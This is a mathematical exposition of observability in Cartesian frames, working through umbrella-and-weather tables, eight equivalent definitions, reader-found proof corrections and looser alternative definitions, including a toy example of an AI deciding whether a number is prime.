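Some facts are neither controllable nor observable. In the sighted frame, four of the sixteen sets are controllable and four others are observable, which leaves eight that are neither. One of these is {ur}, "there is an umbrella and it rains". The person cannot ensure it, and cannot observe it because it depends partly on the umbrella.

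Control theory, the engineering study of how to steer machines and other systems, uses the words "controllable" and "observable" differently. According to the IEEE explainer *Observability*, a system is observable if one can infer its internal state from its inputs and outputs over a finite time, as when working out a battery's remaining charge from measurements. Rudolf Kalman introduced the concept in 1960. Kalman's observer stands outside the system, and observability is a property of the whole system, whereas in a Cartesian frame the agent is the observer and observability is a property of a fact. Westphal (1995), in *Observability*, calls the two engineering concepts mathematical duals of each other. Garrabrant's concepts are not, since in the dual of the blind umbrella frame the weather controls whether it rains, but the person in the original frame does not observe it. An engineer may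 also want a system to be both controllable and observable, but the first theorem rules out that combination for any single fact in a frame with columns.

### Powerless observers and all-powerful agents

Garrabrant's definition looks wrong in three cases. In the first, a bystander has no choices to make, and the environment determines both the weather and whether there is an umbrella.

| | ur | nr | us | ns |
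|---|---|---|---|---|
| **bystander** | ur | nr | us | ns |

The bystander can observe every subset S of W, even though it controls nothing. It has only one row, so the only conditional policy is "if S, take this option; otherwise, take the same option", which it carries out by taking its only option. An agent with no rows can also observe every subset, because it has no options to combine.

The second case treats the umbrella carrier and the weather as a single agent, which can bring about any of the four worlds. Its only column contains all four, so every set except the empty set and W fails the column test. An agent with complete power over the world can therefore observe only trivial facts.

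The third case is a meteor that strikes before the agent is born. The slides for *Cartesian Frames* list eight observable sets for this frame, including {m}, "the meteor strikes", so the agent observes an event that prevents its own existence. All four rows have the entry m in the meteor column, so any row satisfies a policy for what to do in that column.

| Frame | Subsets of W | Pass the column test | Observable | Controllable |
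|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Blind** | 16 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| **Sighted** | 16 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Sighted, with meteor** | 32 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| **Bystander** | 16 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| **All-powerful** | 16 | 2 | 2 | 14 |

Garrabrant replies that the framework is about which choices an agent can make, so the closest thing to an input is whatever the agent can condition its choices on. Observing is then a property of the agent's whole set of options, rather than an action the agent could take, such as turning on the weather forecast.

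This is a good answer for the all-powerful agent. Before it chooses, there is no settled fact about the umbrella or the weather for it to respond to, and if it could respond to one, it could also make that fact false. People often know what they are about to do, but usually because they have already decided, and in a frame a decision amounts to deleting the other rows. Once the agent has a single row left, it observes everything, including its own choice. In the comments on *Knowledge is Freedom*, the author gives as a reason for defining knowledge through choice that the definition comes closer to explaining why an agent that knows its action must already have decided on it.

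A reader asked why anyone would define knowledge in terms of decisions. The author answered that a theory of how to decide must come before a theory of what to believe, or at least along with it. Suppose that people can do magic if and only if they believe they can. They ought to believe it because of what the belief would bring about, not because of any evidence for it. The reader objected that a world able to judge people's inner states could punish any way of deciding, so the example proves little. The reader was more impressed by the arguments that agents reason badly about their alternatives if they can prove what they will do before they decide, and that an agent has to decide what to think about. Both are reasons to study knowledge and decisions together, but neither shows that knowing a fact consists in being able to act on it.

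For a bystander, an agent with no choices, Obs(C) can include facts the agent does not know. Suppose two prisoners have no choices left, and only one has a window. Only that prisoner knows whether it is raining, but if the worlds do not record what the prisoners think, both have the same one-row frame, and Garrabrant's definition counts both as observing whether it is raining. This is harmless when Obs(C) is used to list what an agent's choices can depend on, because the prisoners have no choices.

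Another comment on *Knowledge is Freedom* proposes fixing this by also requiring the agent to be able to demonstrate its knowledge. For any two answers to a question, the agent would have to have a policy that takes different actions in some pair of environments with those answers. A frame has no separate list of actions to compare, and comparing worlds instead wouldn't help, because a world inside S always differs from a world outside it. The nearest equivalent is to require that at least two rows differ somewhere inside S and at least two differ somewhere outside it.

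With this addition, the bystander would no longer observe anything and the unborn agent would no longer observe the meteor, while the sighted person would still observe the weather. But observables would no longer be closed under union. In the meteor frame, rain and sun would each remain observable, since the agent has a real choice in both, but their union, "the meteor does not strike", would not be observable, because all the rows agree when the meteor strikes.

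## Eight equivalent definitions of observability

Garrabrant's test for observation deals with one set of worlds at a time, and so with a yes-or-no question, but many questions have more than two answers. For example, a person looking out the window may learn whether it is rainy, sunny or snowy. Garrabrant therefore gives eight equivalent definitions of observability for a finite partition V = {S₁, …, Sₙ} of a nonempty set of worlds W, with one part for each answer.

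The eight definitions are equivalent, apart from a correction for agents with no options. Two concern the agent's options directly. The other six form three pairs, each based on a different way of taking a frame apart and reassembling it. The agent observes V if the reassembled frame is biextensionally equivalent to the original, which *Cartesian Frames* writes as C ≃ D. Duplicate rows and columns make no difference to this equivalence. In each pair, the general definition requires only that suitable pieces exist, while the constructive definition specifies them.

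### Two direct definitions

Under the first definition, the agent observes V if every part of V belongs to Obs(C). This agrees with the test for a single set S, as long as S is neither empty nor all of W. An agent that observes S also observes its complement, and so observes the partition {S, W∖S}.

The second definition uses conditional policies with any number of branches. Let v(w) be the part of V that contains the world w. The agent observes V if, for every function f from V to A, there is an option a_f such that

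f(v(a_f·e))·e = a_f·e for every e in E.

The function f is a set of instructions, such as "if it rains, do a; if it is sunny, do b; if it snows, do c". The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. In column e, the option a_f produces the world a_f·e. The function v maps this world to the part containing it, and f maps that part to an instruction. Following this instruction in column e must also produce a_f·e.

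With k options and n parts, there are kⁿ sets of instructions to check. The sighted umbrella frame has four options and two parts, so it has 4² = 16 sets. With three kinds of weather, it would have eight options and 8³ = 512 sets. The eight options could still carry out all 512, because many sets of instructions lead to the same behaviour.

The first definition implies the second because the policy can be built one branch at a time. Suppose the instructions are a for rain, b for sun and c for snow. Because the agent observes sun, it has a row that copies b when it is sunny and c otherwise. Because it observes rain, it also has a row that copies a when it rains and the previous row otherwise. This second row matches all three instructions, and a longer list takes more steps of the same kind. Conversely, the second definition implies the first because the policy "if Sᵢ, do a₀; otherwise, do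 a₁" is the special case in which f gives a₀ for Sᵢ and a₁ for every other part.

### The additive definitions

The additive definitions split the frame by its columns. They use two operations, assuming and the product, which now need exact formulas. For a frame C = (A, E, ·) and a set of worlds S,

Assume_S(C) = (A, E_S, ·), where E_S = {e in E : a·e is in S for every a in A}.

So assuming S deletes every column that has any world outside S. The product of C with a second frame D = (B, F, ⋆) is

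C & D = (A × B, E ⊔ F, ⋄),

where (a, b)⋄e = a·e for e in E, and (a, b)⋄f = b⋆f for f in F. The symbol ⊔ means that the product has all the columns of both frames, side by side. Linear logic classes this product as an additive operation, hence the name of the definitions.

In the general additive definition, the agent observes V if there are frames C₁, …, Cₙ such that every world in Cᵢ lies in Sᵢ and

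C ≃ C₁ & … & Cₙ.

The constructive version, which Garrabrant calls the assuming definition, takes the pieces from C itself:

C ≃ Assume_S₁(C) & … & Assume_Sₙ(C).

For the sighted umbrella frame, let R = {ur, nr} be the rainy worlds and Q = {us, ns} the sunny ones. Assuming R leaves only the rain column, in which the four rows give ur, nr, ur and nr. Two of these rows are duplicates. Assuming Q leaves only the sun column, which also has two duplicates. Without them, the pieces are:

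| | rain |
|---|---|
| **carry** | ur |
| **leave** | nr |

| | sun |
|---|---|
| **carry** | us |
| **leave** | ns |

Their product has 2 × 2 = 4 rows and two columns:

| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| **carry in rain, carry in sun** | ur | us |
| **carry in rain, leave in sun** | ur | ns |
| **leave in rain, carry in sun** | nr | us |
| **leave in rain, leave in sun** | nr | ns |

This is the sighted frame, so the person observes the weather. If one keeps the duplicates, the product has sixteen rows, one for each set of instructions, and each of the four different rows appears four times.

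The blind frame has the same two pieces, since assuming rain leaves ur and nr, and assuming sun leaves us and ns. Their product is again the sighted frame, which does not match the blind frame, so the blind person fails the test.

A partition can also fail because assuming deletes too much. The question of whether there is an umbrella has the parts {ur, us} and {nr, ns}. In the sighted frame, each column contains worlds from both parts, so assuming either part deletes both columns. The product of two frames without columns has no columns either, so it cannot match the original. The assuming definition therefore already includes the column test.

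To see that these definitions agree with the direct ones, suppose C is a product C₁ & D, where C₁ contains only worlds in S₁ and D contains only worlds outside it. Each row of C is a pair of one row from C₁ and one from D. To copy (a₁, b₁) inside S₁ and (a₂, b₂) outside it, the agent chooses (a₁, b₂). So S₁ is observable, and the same argument covers the other parts.

Conversely, suppose an agent with at least one option can carry out every set of instructions. Then every column lies in a single part of V, so the pieces Assume_Sᵢ(C) together contain all the original columns. A row of their product has the form (a₁, …, aₙ) and has the same worlds as the original row that carries out aᵢ in each Sᵢ. Every original row a also appears in the product as (a, …, a). The two tables therefore differ only in duplicate rows.

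Garrabrant's version of this argument gives a morphism in each direction and shows that composing them in either order gives a morphism "homotopic" to the identity. Frames related in this way are called homotopy equivalent, and *Cartesian Frames* notes that homotopy equivalence is provably the same as biextensional equivalence.

### The multiplicative definitions

The multiplicative definitions split the agent but not the world. They treat the person at the window as a team of two, where one member decides what to do in rain and the other decides what to do in sun.

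The operation that forms a team is the tensor. For frames C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆),

C ⊗ D = (A × B, hom(C, D*), ⋄).

Here D* is the dual of D, and hom(C, D*) is the set of morphisms from C to D*. Each morphism is a pair of functions, g from A to F and h from B to E, such that

a·h(b) = b⋆g(a) for every a in A and b in B.

This shared world is the entry (a, b)⋄(g, h). A row (a, b) of the tensor is one choice by each member of the team. A column (g, h) gives what each member faces as a result of the other's choice. If the second member chooses b, the first faces the column h(b), and if the first chooses a, the second faces g(a). The equation requires the two members to end up in the same world.

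A simple case is the tensor of C with 1_S, the frame whose agent has one option and a promise that the world will be in S. Because there is only one option, h picks a single column of C, and the equation requires every world in that column to be in S. So 1_S ⊗ C is Assume_S(C), up to labels, and the team is the original agent with the promise added.

The definitions also need the idea of being powerless outside a set. An agent is powerless outside S if, for every column e and all options a₀ and a₁,

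if a₀·e is outside S, then a₀·e = a₁·e.

In a table, this means that each column either lies wholly inside S or has the same world in every row, so the agent's choice can make a difference only in columns inside S.

The general multiplicative definition is that the agent observes V if

C ≃ C₁ ⊗ … ⊗ Cₙ,

where the agent of each Cᵢ is powerless outside Sᵢ. The constructive definition uses

Cᵢ = Assume_Sᵢ(C) & 1_Tᵢ,

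where Tᵢ is the set of worlds outside Sᵢ that appear somewhere in C. The first factor gives the agent its choices inside Sᵢ. The second adds a column for each other world, and the agent can't change anything in those columns.

In the sighted frame, this gives one frame for the member who decides in rain and one for the member who decides in sun. The tables again omit duplicates.

| | rain | us | ns |
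|---|---|---|---|
| **carry in rain** | ur | us | ns |
| **leave in rain** | nr | us | ns |

| | sun | ur | nr |
|---|---|---|---|
| **carry in sun** | us | ur | nr |
| **leave in sun** | ns | ur | nr |

To find the columns of the tensor, one looks for every pair (g, h) that satisfies the equation. Each member has two options, and each of these can lead the other member to face any of three columns. That makes 3⁴ = 81 candidates, but only two work:

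| | If the sun member carries, the rain member faces | If the sun member leaves it, the rain member faces | If the rain member carries, the sun member faces | If the rain member leaves it, the sun member faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **first column** | rain | rain | ur | nr |
| **second column** | us | ns | sun | sun |

In the first column it rains, and only the rain member's choice determines whether the result is ur or nr. In the second it is sunny, and only the sun member's choice determines whether the result is us or ns. The team's four rows and two columns therefore form the sighted frame again.

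The proof that such a team observes S₁ uses the same idea. It combines all members except the first into a second agent, which is powerless inside S₁ because the parts its members can affect all lie outside S₁. To copy (a₁, b₁) inside S₁ and (a₂, b₂) outside it, the team chooses (a₁, b₂). If the resulting world is in S₁, the second agent's choice made no difference, so (a₁, b₁) would have led to the same world. If it is outside S₁, the first agent's choice made no difference, so (a₂, b₂) would have led to the same world.

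To prove the other direction, Garrabrant starts from the assuming definition and shows that the tensor of the constructed pieces gives back the original frame. This takes more work because the tensor does not generally distribute over the product, so he cannot multiply out the expression. He lists all the morphisms that could serve as columns and shows that they correspond to the original columns, as the two surviving candidates do in the umbrella example.

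### Updateful and updateless observation

Garrabrant calls the additive definition updateful and the multiplicative definition updateless. An updateful agent that sees rain treats the sunny worlds as though they do not exist. In the additive pieces, the table for the agent that decides in rain has a single column, rain, and omits the worlds us and ns. An updateless agent keeps those worlds but treats its choice as having no effect on them. In the multiplicative pieces, the table for the agent that decides in rain still has columns for us and ns, and each of these columns has the same entry in both rows.

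Each additive piece limits where the world can end up, while each multiplicative piece limits what the agent's choice can affect. An additive piece describes the whole original agent in a smaller environment, whereas a multiplicative piece describes a subagent, one member of a team, whose environment includes the other members' decisions.

The equivalence theorem means that the choice between the two definitions makes no difference when an agent truly observes something. Garrabrant prefers the updateless definition, although it is more complicated, because he expects it to work better when observation is only approximate, such as when a subagent has a very small effect on the worlds where it does not make its observation.

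Suppose the window is misty and makes some sunny days look rainy. The person can respond to how the weather looks, but the worlds differ only in the actual weather and whether the person carries the umbrella.

| | rain, looks like rain | sun, looks like sun | sun, looks like rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **always carry** | ur | us | us |
| **carry if it looks like rain** | ur | ns | us |
| **carry if it looks like sun** | nr | us | ns |
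| **never carry** | nr | ns | ns |

The weather passes the column test, but the person does not observe it. Observing it would require eight different rows, one for each pairing of the two rainy segments with the four sunny ones, and the person has only four.

The updateful way to model "it looks like rain" is to assume that it rains, which removes both sunny columns. But in the last column, the person's response to apparent rain decides between us and ns. An updateless model can keep this column and describe the part of the person that responds to apparent rain as nearly powerless when it isn't raining, since its choice affects a sunny world only when mist makes it look like rain.

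This example supports Garrabrant's preference, but it does not prove that the updateless definition gives better approximations in general. A frame has no probabilities, so it cannot represent how rarely the mist misleads the person. To compare the accuracy of the two approaches, one would have to add some measure of how large an effect is.

### Internalizing and then externalizing

The last pair of definitions moves the question V into the agent and then back to the environment. Internalizing V gives the agent the power to decide its answer, and externalizing V takes that power away.

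To internalize V, group the columns by the answers they give. Two columns e and e′ belong to the same group if v(a·e) = v(a·e′) for every option a. Let 𝓕 be the resulting partition of E, and let E/𝓕 be the set of functions that pick one column from each group. Then

Internal_V(C) = (𝓕 × A, E/𝓕, ⋆), where (f, a)⋆q = a·q(f).

The new agent chooses a group f as well as an option a. The environment only specifies, for each group, which column in it would occur if the agent chose that group.

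Externalizing does the same to the rows. Two options a and a′ belong to the same group if v(a·e) = v(a′·e) for every column e. Let 𝓑 be the resulting partition of A, and let A/𝓑 be the set of functions that pick one option from each group. Then

External_V(C) = (A/𝓑, 𝓑 × E, ⋆), where q⋆(b, e) = q(b)·e.

The environment now chooses the group b, and the agent has to have an option ready for each group.

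The constructive definition is that an agent with at least one option observes V if

C ≃ External_V(Internal_V(C)).

The general definition requires only that C match the result of internalizing and then externalizing V in some frame, which need not be C. Under both definitions, an agent with no options observes every V.

In the sighted frame, rain and sun give different answers to the weather question, so each forms a group of its own. There is only one way to pick a column from each group, so internalizing leaves one column. The rows are the 2 × 4 = 8 pairs of a kind of weather and an old option. The pair (rain, u↔s), for example, gives nr, because someone who carries an umbrella only in the sun goes without one in the rain. Each of the four worlds appears twice, and without duplicates the table is:

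| | the only column |
|---|---|
| **rain, carry** | ur |
| **rain, leave** | nr |
| **sun, carry** | us |
| **sun, leave** | ns |

This is the all-powerful agent. Externalizing the weather starts by grouping these rows by weather, with ur and nr in one group and us and ns in the other. The agent then has 2 × 2 = 4 ways to pick one row from each group, and the environment chooses between the two groups. The result is the sighted frame.

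The agent no longer controls the weather but can still make its other choices depend on it. Garrabrant identifies this ability with observing V.

The same steps turn the blind frame into the all-powerful agent and then into the sighted one. Since the result does not match the blind frame, the blind person again fails the test. Externalizing alone would not have revealed this. In each column, the blind frame's two options give the same weather, so they form one group, and externalizing the weather changes nothing. The test therefore needs the earlier step, in which the agent briefly gains the power to choose the weather along with everything else. One reader of the posts claimed that externalizing V always leaves an agent that can observe V, and a reply gave the blind frame as a counterexample.

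The umbrella partition is not observable in the sighted frame. Internalizing it gives the same all-powerful agent, because rain and sun again form separate groups. But externalizing the partition groups ur with us and nr with ns, so the new agent chooses the weather and the environment chooses whether there is an umbrella. These roles are reversed in the original frame, so the result doesn't match it.

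The equivalence proof uses the sum and the product. In the product C₁ & … & Cₙ, the environment decides which frame is in play, while in the sum C₁ ⊕ … ⊕ Cₙ the agent decides. Suppose each Cᵢ contains only worlds in Sᵢ, the agent has at least one option, and every part of V occurs somewhere in the table. Then choosing a frame means choosing the answer to V, and so

Internal_V(C₁ & … & Cₙ) ≃ C₁ ⊕ … ⊕ Cₙ

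External_V(C₁ ⊕ … ⊕ Cₙ) ≃ C₁ & … & Cₙ.

Internalizing and then externalizing V therefore preserves an additive splitting of C. For the converse, Garrabrant shows that any frame produced this way is a product with one factor for each part of V that occurs. A reader pointed out that this leaves out parts that never occur, and suggested giving each of them the frame ⊤, which has one row and no columns. This works because taking the product with ⊤ leaves the columns unchanged and adds no new combinations of worlds to the rows.

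### Conditions and corrections

All eight definitions are for finite partitions. Garrabrant thinks that many of them extend to infinite ones, but he does not pursue this.

The set W must also be nonempty, because otherwise the first two definitions would not be equivalent. If W were empty, its only partition would have no parts, so an agent with no options would satisfy the first definition. It would fail the second, which would require an option that implements the one function from an empty V to A. Garrabrant added the condition on W after a reader pointed out this case.

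The internalizing and externalizing definitions also need an explicit exception for agents with no options, because externalizing always leaves at least one row. Even when there are no groups of options to choose from, there is one way to make no choices, and it counts as a row. A frame with no rows therefore cannot match the result, although its agent observes everything under the direct definitions.

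The multiplicative definitions originally lacked this exception, and a reader found a counterexample in the frame null, which has no rows or columns. If V is a partition with two parts, assuming either part leaves null unchanged, and null & null is null, so V is observable under the additive definitions.

In the constructive multiplicative definition, T₁ and T₂ are empty because no worlds appear in null, so each 1_Tᵢ has one row and no columns. The product of null with this frame is null, so both pieces are null. Their tensor, null ⊗ null, has no rows, and its columns are the pairs (g, h) of functions from the empty set to itself that satisfy the equation. Only one such function exists, so there is only one pair, and it satisfies the equation because there is nothing to check. Therefore null ⊗ null has one column, while null has none. Neither frame has duplicates to delete, so they are not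 equivalent.

The reader confirmed that an exception for agents with no options repairs the multiplicative definitions. Strictly, only the constructive form needs this exception. The general form allows any suitable pieces, so it can use null and ⊤, whose tensor null ⊗ ⊤ is null. The tensor has no columns because there is no function from ⊤'s single option to null's empty set of columns. Both agents also count as powerless outside any set, since neither frame has a column in which a choice could make a difference.

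Readers also found a gap in the proof of the constructive multiplicative definition, at the point where Garrabrant lists the columns of the tensor. In the umbrella example, the proof has to show that if the rain member faces the rain column when the sun member carries an umbrella, it also does when the sun member leaves the umbrella behind. The original argument treated the column that the rain member faces as the resulting world, which is actually ur or nr depending on what the rain member does.

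The conclusion can fail if a frame has duplicate columns. Suppose the rain member's frame has two identical rain columns, perhaps for rain in two different towns that the worlds do not distinguish. Each of the sun member's two options could then lead to either column, which makes four morphisms where the proof allows two. All four give the same column of worlds in the tensor, so the extra morphisms don't matter up to biextensional equivalence. A reader, with help from Rohin Shah, repaired the proof by deleting duplicates from the pieces at the start. The proof then works because two columns with the same entries must be the same column.

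The same proof also merges two parts of V into one and relies on

Assume_S₁(C) & Assume_S₂(C) ≃ Assume_S₁∪S₂(C).

The post originally claimed that these frames were the same up to labels. This is false if C has more than one option, because with k options the left side has k² rows and the right side has k (sixteen and four in the sighted frame). The reader showed, again with Shah's help, that the frames are biextensionally equivalent whenever S₁ and S₂ are disjoint and both observable. This weaker claim is enough for the proof.

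Errors like these are a good reason to have a computer check the proofs. Ramana Kumar said he had formalised the results on Cartesian frames in the theorem prover HOL, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from stated rules, and that this work had recently become public. His remark appears in the chat reproduced in *Finite Factored Sets*, the transcript of a talk on Garrabrant's later theory of time. Kumar did not list the theorems he had formalised, so it is unclear from his remark whether HOL has checked the equivalence of all eight definitions.

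Even a complete formal proof of equivalence would not answer the philosophical objections to the definition. The bystander, for example, observes the weather under all eight definitions. The additive version splits its single row into a rainy piece and a sunny piece, and the product of the two pieces restores the row. The equivalence shows that the definitions pick out one mathematical property, but it gives no new reason to think that this property is observation.

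### Choosing a definition

For a small table, the assuming definition is usually the easiest to apply, because it requires only deleting columns and recombining rows. If every column lies in a single part of V and the agent has at least one option, it also shows which rows are missing, because the product contains them along with all the original rows. For the person who lacks only the policy of carrying an umbrella in the sun, the product has four rows, and the extra one is the missing policy. In this situation, the other two constructive definitions produce the same table but take more work.

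A general definition may be more convenient for proving that an agent can observe V, since any suitable pieces will do. A constructive definition is better for proving that the agent cannot, because it requires comparing the original frame with only one candidate, whereas a general definition would require ruling out every possible set of pieces.

The conditional policies definition best explains what observation means in this framework because it refers directly to what the agent could do. However, it is slow to check by hand, and it does not make it obvious that duplicate rows and columns are irrelevant, which is immediate from the definitions that use ≃.

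The multiplicative definitions suit questions about the parts of an agent, such as which part acts on a given observation, and are the natural starting point for a theory of imperfect observation. Internalizing and externalizing best show how observation differs from control, since the agent gains control of V and then gives it up. Garrabrant also uses externalizing to build his account of an agent that acts over time.

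## Definitions of observability that disagree

Under all eight definitions, an agent observes a fact only if it has a row for every policy that depends on that fact. Garrabrant has suggested several ways to loosen this strict condition. The looser versions are not equivalent to the standard definition or to each other, so the right one to use depends on the question.

### Telling two cases apart

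The standard test sorts every world into S or its complement, but an agent can sometimes tell two kinds of world apart without being able to classify the rest. Suppose the person with the umbrella relies on a sensor that shows either "rain" or "sun". The sensor is always right on rainy and sunny days, but on foggy days it may show either. Each world specifies whether the person has the umbrella and what the actual weather is, with f for fog.

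| | rain | sun | fog, sensor shows rain | fog, sensor shows sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **always carry** | ur | us | uf | uf |
| **carry if sensor shows rain** | ur | ns | uf | nf |
| **carry if sensor shows sun** | nr | us | nf | uf |
| **never carry** | nr | ns | nf | nf |

Rain, sun and fog all pass the column test, but the person observes none of them. Rain has two distinct inside segments and four distinct outside segments, so the person would need eight rows but has only four. Sun would also need eight, and fog would need sixteen. One missing policy is "carry the umbrella if it rains, otherwise leave it", which would require leaving it in fog even when the sensor shows rain.

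Still, the person clearly responds to the difference between rain and sun. Garrabrant mentions a more general definition that captures this. Let S and T be two sets of worlds with no world in common. An agent can distinguish S from T if, for all options a₀ and a₁, it has an option a such that, for every column e,

- a·e is either a₀·e or a₁·e,
- if a·e is in S, then a·e = a₀·e, and
- if a·e is in T, then a·e = a₁·e.

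If T is the complement of S, this is the standard definition of observing S. The person with the sensor can distinguish rain from sun by copying a₀ when the sensor shows rain and a₁ when it shows sun. In fog, the person copies one of the two options, and the definition does not specify which.

The first condition is needed because without it an agent could pass by avoiding both S and T. Suppose an agent has complete power over three worlds, s, t and x, so its table has one column and a row for each world. Without the first condition, it could answer every choice of a₀ and a₁ with the row for x, and would count as distinguishing {s} from {t}. With the condition, it fails when a₀ gives t and a₁ gives s, because a must then give s or t, and either one breaks the rules.

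The same argument shows that if an agent distinguishes S from T, no column can contain a world from each. A column can still contain worlds in S alongside worlds in neither set. Suppose the person can see the weather and chooses whether to go out, and every day spent at home is the same world. "Out in the rain" is not observable, because the rain column also contains the world where the person stays at home. But the person can distinguish "out in the rain" from "out in the sun" by following a₀ in rain and a₁ in sun. This definition is therefore useful for facts that are partly up to the agent, as well as for unreliable sensors.

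Even under this definition, an agent can ensure S and distinguish it from T only if T never occurs. If the agent can ensure S, every column contains a world in S, so being able to distinguish S from T as well means that no column can contain a world in T.

### Leaving details out of the worlds

Whether an agent observes a fact also depends on how much detail the worlds contain. Suppose the person has to open the curtains to see the weather, and the worlds record whether the curtains are open. Carrying an umbrella after seeing the rain then leads to a different world from carrying one without looking. The weather is unobservable because no row matches "carry without looking" in rain and "leave it without looking" in sun, since the person has to open the curtains to respond to the weather. If the worlds omit the curtains, this is the sighted umbrella frame, in which the person observes the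 weather.

Control does not change in this way, as Garrabrant's post *Functors and Coarse Worlds* (2020) explains. Let p be a function from detailed worlds W to coarser worlds V. For any set T of coarse worlds, let S be its preimage, the set of detailed worlds that p sends into T. For every cell, p(a·e) is in T exactly when a·e is in S, so a row lies wholly inside T in the coarse frame exactly when it lies wholly inside S in the detailed frame, and likewise for wholly outside. T is therefore ensurable, preventable or controllable in the coarse frame exactly when the same is true of S in the detailed frame.

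The two sets must match exactly. The blind person controls {ur, us}, and both worlds in that set become "dry". But the preimage of "dry" also contains ns, so the blind person does not control staying dry.

If S is observable in the detailed frame, then T is observable in the coarse one, but the converse can fail. To prove the implication, suppose the row a implements "if S, do a₀; otherwise, do a₁" in the detailed frame. Where p(a·e) is in T, a·e is in S, so a·e = a₀·e and p(a·e) = p(a₀·e). The same reasoning covers a₁ outside T. The post's proof instead uses the additive definition, which Garrabrant had introduced for single sets one post earlier, and coarsens each factor of the product.

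The converse fails because coarsening can turn an inexact copy of a₀ into an exact one. A mixed column stays mixed, however, because a column contains worlds both inside and outside T after coarsening exactly when it contained worlds both inside and outside S before. Leaving out details can therefore make the weather observable, but not a fact that the agent's own choice helps to determine.

The example in the post is an AI that must say whether a number is prime. It has six strategies. It can work out the answer and give it correctly or incorrectly, which uses a lot of energy and makes it hot. It can also say "prime" or "not prime" without working out the answer, either staying cool or wasting energy. Each world is labeled with three letters: P or N for a prime or nonprime number, A or I for an accurate or inaccurate answer, and H or C for hot or cool.

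| | prime | nonprime |
|---|---|---|
| **compute, answer correctly** | PAH | NAH |
| **compute, answer incorrectly** | PIH | NIH |
| **say "prime", stay cool** | PAC | NIC |
| **say "not prime", stay cool** | PIC | NAC |
| **say "prime", waste energy** | PAH | NIH |
| **say "not prime", waste energy** | PIH | NAH |

The AI does not observe whether the number is prime. Each column contains four different worlds, so observing this would require sixteen rows, and ten of them are missing. One missing row is PAC, NAC, which copies the cool "prime" strategy for primes and the cool "not prime" strategy for other numbers, so the AI would always be right without doing the work. Eight of the others would make the AI hot for one kind of number and cool for the other, which it could do only if it already knew which kind it had.

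Deleting the third letter leaves two worlds in each column. The six strategies become four different rows, because wasting energy now looks the same as not thinking. Observability requires four different rows, so the AI observes whether the number is prime.

Removing the two cool strategies has a similar effect without changing the worlds. The remaining four rows contain every combination of PAH or PIH with NAH or NIH. An AI that always runs hot therefore observes primality even in the detailed frame, but it no longer does so if it is given the option of staying cool.

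*Functors and Coarse Worlds* concludes that whether an agent observes a fact depends on the level of description as well as on the agent and the fact. An agent that follows a conditional policy differs internally from one that always does the same thing, and observation requires a description that omits this difference.

In the limiting case, each world records the agent's whole policy, so no two rows have the same world in any column. Let S be a fact that holds throughout one column and fails throughout another, and let a₀ and a₁ be different rows. A row that carries out "if S, do a₀; otherwise, do a₁" would have to match a₀ in the first column and a₁ in the second. It would therefore have to be both rows, which is impossible. So in this case, an agent with at least two options observes only facts that hold everywhere in its table or nowhere.

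Extra detail does not always have this effect. The post also describes a way to go from coarse worlds to detailed ones, in which the environment fills in the missing details. For each coarse column, the new frame has one column for every function q that assigns each coarse world a detailed version of itself. In the prime example, each of the four coarse worlds can be hot or cool, so there are 2⁴ = 16 such functions and 2 × 16 = 32 columns. Many are duplicates, leaving eight distinct columns. The AI still observes primality, because if two rows led to the same coarse world, q sends both to the same detailed world, so exact copies remain exact. Details interfere with observation when they depend on which policy the agent chose, as the heat does in the original frame, but not when the environment fills them in through q.

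A modeller should therefore leave out only details that do not matter to the question. The coarse frame is a good model of what the AI can say in response to a number, but a bad one for deciding whether the AI should compute the answer at all, because it omits the resources needed to compute a correct answer.

### Observing a fact after externalizing it

Externalizing S groups the agent's options by whether they make S true in each column, then lets the environment choose the group. Garrabrant has suggested an alternative definition under which an agent observes S if S is observable in the resulting frame. He describes it as weaker than the standard definition and thinks it may be closer to philosophical intuition.

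The blind umbrella frame separates the two definitions. The options u and n give different answers to "is there an umbrella?", so externalizing this question puts each in a group of its own. The agent has only one way to pick an option from each group, and its table becomes a single row:

| | carry, rain | carry, sun | leave, rain | leave, sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **the only option** | ur | us | nr | ns |

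This agent observes everything, including whether there is an umbrella, which the original agent controlled and so could not observe. Externalizing the weather, however, leaves the blind frame unchanged, so the person still cannot observe the weather.

This agrees with common sense, since people usually know whether they have decided to take an umbrella even if they don't know whether it is raining. The alternative definition also reverses the odd result that the all-powerful agent observes only trivial facts. Externalizing any S splits the agent's options into those that make S true and those that make it false. The truth of S is settled within each group, so the agent can respond to it.

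Any agent that observes S in the standard sense also observes it under this definition. If S is observable in the standard sense, no column is mixed, so in each column either all the options lead to worlds in S or none do. The options therefore form one group, and externalizing changes nothing, except that an agent with no options gains one and still observes everything.

In general, the alternative definition amounts to applying the standard test separately to each group of options. The agent chooses from each group independently, so the agent passes if, for any a₀ and a₁ in the same group, that group also contains a row that copies a₀ where S holds and a₁ elsewhere.

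A group with only one option passes automatically, which produces some bad results. In the blind frame, all sixteen subsets except "it rains" and "it is sunny" now count as observable. The observable subsets include {ur}, "it rains and there is an umbrella", but a person who has decided to carry an umbrella and cannot see outside should not know whether this is true. The observable subsets are also not closed under union, because {ur} and {nr} are both observable but their union, "it rains", is not.

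This is the same problem as with the bystander, and it disappears here if the person has another decision to make. Suppose the blind person also chooses a red or a blue coat, and the worlds record its colour. Externalizing "there is an umbrella" leaves two coats to choose from in each group. The coat can depend on whether the person has an umbrella, so this fact still counts as observable. But "it rains and there is an umbrella" no longer does, because a person with an umbrella would have to be able to wear red in the rain and blue in the sun. Garrabrant's suggestion fits intuition much better when the agent has a choice left after the fact is settled.

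Coarsening can also reveal new observables, so Garrabrant wondered whether one could unify it with the way an agent gains observations over time, which he models by externalizing earlier choices. A reader gave some evidence against this. Suppose one changes every "cool" to "hot" in the prime example instead of deleting the temperature. The AI then observes primality, but externalizing a partition of the original frame could never produce this table, because externalizing rearranges worlds without removing any, and the new table has no cool worlds.

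This rules out an exact match between the two operations, but a more general account could still cover both. The two definitions in this section also disagree directly. Externalizing primality leaves the AI's frame unchanged, so the AI still fails to observe primality, whereas coarsening makes it observable. The results are reversed for the blind person's umbrella, where externalizing gives observability but coarsening cannot, because the columns are mixed.

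### Infinitely many possible answers

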